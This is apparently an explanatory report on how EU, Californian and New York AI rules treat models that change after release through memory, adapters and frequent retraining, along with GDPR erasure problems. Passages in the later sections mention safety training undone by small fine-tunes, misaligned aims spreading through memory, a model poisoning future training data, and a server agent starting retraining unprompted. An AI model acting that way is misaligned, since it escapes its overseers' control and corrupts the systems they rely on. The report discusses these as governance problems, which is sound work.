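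Companies will also need to know when a trial counts as a release. Cursor and Meta both tested retrained models on some of their users before giving them to everyone. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, separate rules allow such tests but require a written plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. CERRE finds no equivalent provision for general-purpose models and asks the Commission to clarify how the exemption applies to live trials.

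### General-purpose models and the one-third test

A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is not automatically high-risk. It becomes high-risk if someone changes its intended purpose to one of the listed uses, for example by building a tool on it that ranks job applicants. CERRE finds the legal position less clear when a firm gives all its staff a general assistant and the personnel department starts using it to compare candidates. Memory could make this more common. A copy that starts by summarising CVs may collect notes on what each manager looks for, and after a few months it may be ranking candidates though nobody decided that it should.

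The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside such products. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

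A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* instead states that modifiers become providers only if they exceed this threshold. Even then, they need to document only their changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

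Few customers' adapters will come near the threshold. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Suppose a law firm trains an adapter on 10 million tokens of contracts, for a model with 100 billion weights. This takes roughly

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

 If the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 500,000 times as much.

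Suppose a company retrains another developer's model of the same size every five hours, on two billion tokens each time. Each update takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, far below the threshold. If the Commission added the updates together, the company would pass the threshold after about 2,800 updates, or 19 months.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the European Commission treats all of the original developer's later work on a model, including fine-tuning after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer can therefore retrain its model every five hours without legally creating a new one. It still has to keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue to manage the risks.

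Computation is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues undermined a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which would take far less than a third of the original computation.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to continue.

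### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards that total. These developers must publish a report on each new model, or "substantially modified" version of an existing one, when they release it.

The law leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to need a new report. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change. The public can see the company's rule and complain if it seems too lax. However, a rule based on new releases might not cover changes in individual copies.

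New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow California's more closely.

### Three kinds of change

The table applies these rules to a new memory entry, a customer's adapter, and a model that gets a new checkpoint every five hours. Authorities might interpret some of the rules differently.

| Rule | New memory entry | Customer's adapter | Checkpoint every five hours |
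|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Exempt if the provider planned and assessed this kind of learning. Otherwise it counts if it affects compliance or changes the purpose | The same test applies, and a customer who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider | Exempt while the changes stay within the plan. Otherwise any update could require a new assessment |
| EU one-third test | Does not apply, because no training takes place | Almost always far below the threshold | Never a new model if the original developer makes the update. For anyone else, the answer may depend on whether updates are added together |
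| California's SB 53 | Unlikely to count as a modified model | Depends partly on who trains and releases it | Depends on how the developer defines a substantial modification |

When a general assistant isn't put to a high-risk use, none of these rules clearly requires anyone to approve a memory entry or an ordinary adapter. Yet in experiments, both memory and small adapters considerably weakened models' refusals.

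### Rules written for finished models

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that laws of this kind treat a model as a finished product. Thresholds based on training computation are a proxy for what a model can do. If copies can gain abilities in use, that proxy would become less reliable and audits done before release would go out of date. Such learning may also eventually produce at least as many models as users.

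Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, imagines a developer that has trained its model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and after an insurance agent has used it for a long time, it learns to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but did not intend it and probably could not have detected it. The developer knows the most about such risks but no longer controls what the model learns.

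EU law partly settles who is responsible if the system is high-risk, a category that includes systems that price life and health insurance. If the provider planned for the system to learn from insurance agents, it remains responsible for keeping that learning within the plan. Otherwise, the agent's firm might have become the new provider without knowing it, and would then have to reassess the system despite being the party least able to do so.

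Some scholars would regulate AI companies' practices instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could weaken this approach too, because important changes would happen after the company finished its own work. Regulators could respond by monitoring individual copies, which would threaten users' privacy, or by limiting how developers allow models to change. These limits seem more practical for a company that keeps every copy on its own servers. They would be much harder to enforce if people trained adapters on their own computers.

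Wilf-Townsend calls these predictions speculative, since learning after release might turn out to be little more than better memory.

### When companies reassess their own models

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases, describing its tests of that model. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February under the third version of its safety policy, assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models used only internally. The company expected to publish such a report every three to six months. It also assessed some model variants separately, including a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that refused requests less often.

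A new release or the passing of a set period can therefore prompt an assessment. This suits a company that releases a new model every few months. But a model updated every five hours would go through about 440 checkpoints in three months, and a customer's copy that had collected notes for a month would not ordinarily lead the company to write either document. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release, but this promise also concerns new versions, not what one copy has learned.

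In Redwood Research's 2025 article, Mallen wrote that, as far as he knew, no leading company's safety policy or published research mentioned dealing with values that spread through memory. Anthropic's later report comes closer. Its section on safeguards against sabotage discusses constraints on the spread of complex plans and of "context-dependent misalignment", bad aims that a model shows only in some situations. The report also considers how a model might poison the training data of future models, which was the final step in Mallen's scenario. This general discussion of how misalignment spreads does not amount to a rule that a copy must be retested once its memory has changed by a certain amount.

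### Who may start an update

Rules on reassessment help only if somebody knows that an update is coming. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that process personal data, describes tools that start retraining automatically when monitoring detects a fall in performance. No person then decides on that particular update, because whoever set the trigger in effect made the decision, perhaps a year earlier.

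The chapter recommends that teams keep versions of their code and models so that they can trace what changed, check the results of automatic tests, and restore an earlier version. It advises extra care before letting software both retrain and release a system that uses personal data.

A company could also separate the permission to propose an update from the permission to release it. An agent that maintains a firm's servers might have enough access to start a training run, and might do so simply because retraining looks like a good way to fix a fault. If only a named person can put the resulting checkpoint into use, the mistake stays in testing. The same division would work for adapters. Having a person approve every memory entry would be impractical, but a company could require approval for entries in a store that many copies share.

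### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

An investigator wants a full record of what a copy learned and when. But under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company should not keep personal data longer than it needs to, and people can ask it to erase data about them.

The AI Act can instead require a company to keep data. Since July 2026, the AI Office has supervised most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office can order a company to give it access to such a system and to keep all the data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance. Data protection law allows a company to keep data that another law obliges it to keep, so such an order could delay a deletion, but it could not recover anything already deleted.

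*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends recording what a company deleted, when, and who authorised it. Such a log can prove that an entry existed without repeating its contents, as the redaction function in Anthropic's memory stores does. But the log must contain few details to protect anyone, because a line such as "Deleted a note about a cancer diagnosis" would reveal what the user wanted to remove.

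Deleting a memory entry is fairly simple if the company can find every copy and summary of it. Once data have shaped the weights, there is no single entry to delete. A toy model with one weight shows the difficulty. The weight starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards a target. Anna's example has a target of 4, so the weight moves to 2. Ben's has a target of 10, so the weight then moves to 6. If Anna asks for erasure, the company might subtract the 2 her example added, which leaves 4. But a model trained only on Ben's example would have reached 5. Subtracting Anna's step does not remove her influence, because her data also changed where Ben's training started.

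A real model has billions of weights and may have gone through thousands of later updates. The surest remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the person's data arrived and train again without that data. This may be affordable for a customer's adapter, because the company can discard it and train a new one on the remaining examples.

Erasing a user's data is much harder when a model updates every five hours. If a user asks for erasure after 30 days, the company will have released about 144 checkpoints since that person's data first went in. Retraining without the data would mean repeating all those updates, and even this would not recreate the model that would have existed without the user, because the later training data came from people responding to models that the user's data had already influenced. Restoring any of those checkpoints in a rollback would also bring that influence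 back.

Researchers are developing "machine unlearning" methods to remove or suppress the influence of particular data without retraining the model from scratch. The chapter notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, wants companies to consider such techniques despite the technical difficulties. Suppression is easier to achieve than removal and can be mistaken for it. A model that declines to give someone's address may still have the address in its weights, and a differently worded question might bring it out.

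The chapter also warns that the model itself may fall under data protection rules unless the company can show that nobody can extract personal data from it. An old checkpoint kept for auditors could then need the same protection as the original records, and a deletion date. A company can avoid much of this conflict by keeping personal details in a memory store and removing them from the data it uses to train the weights.
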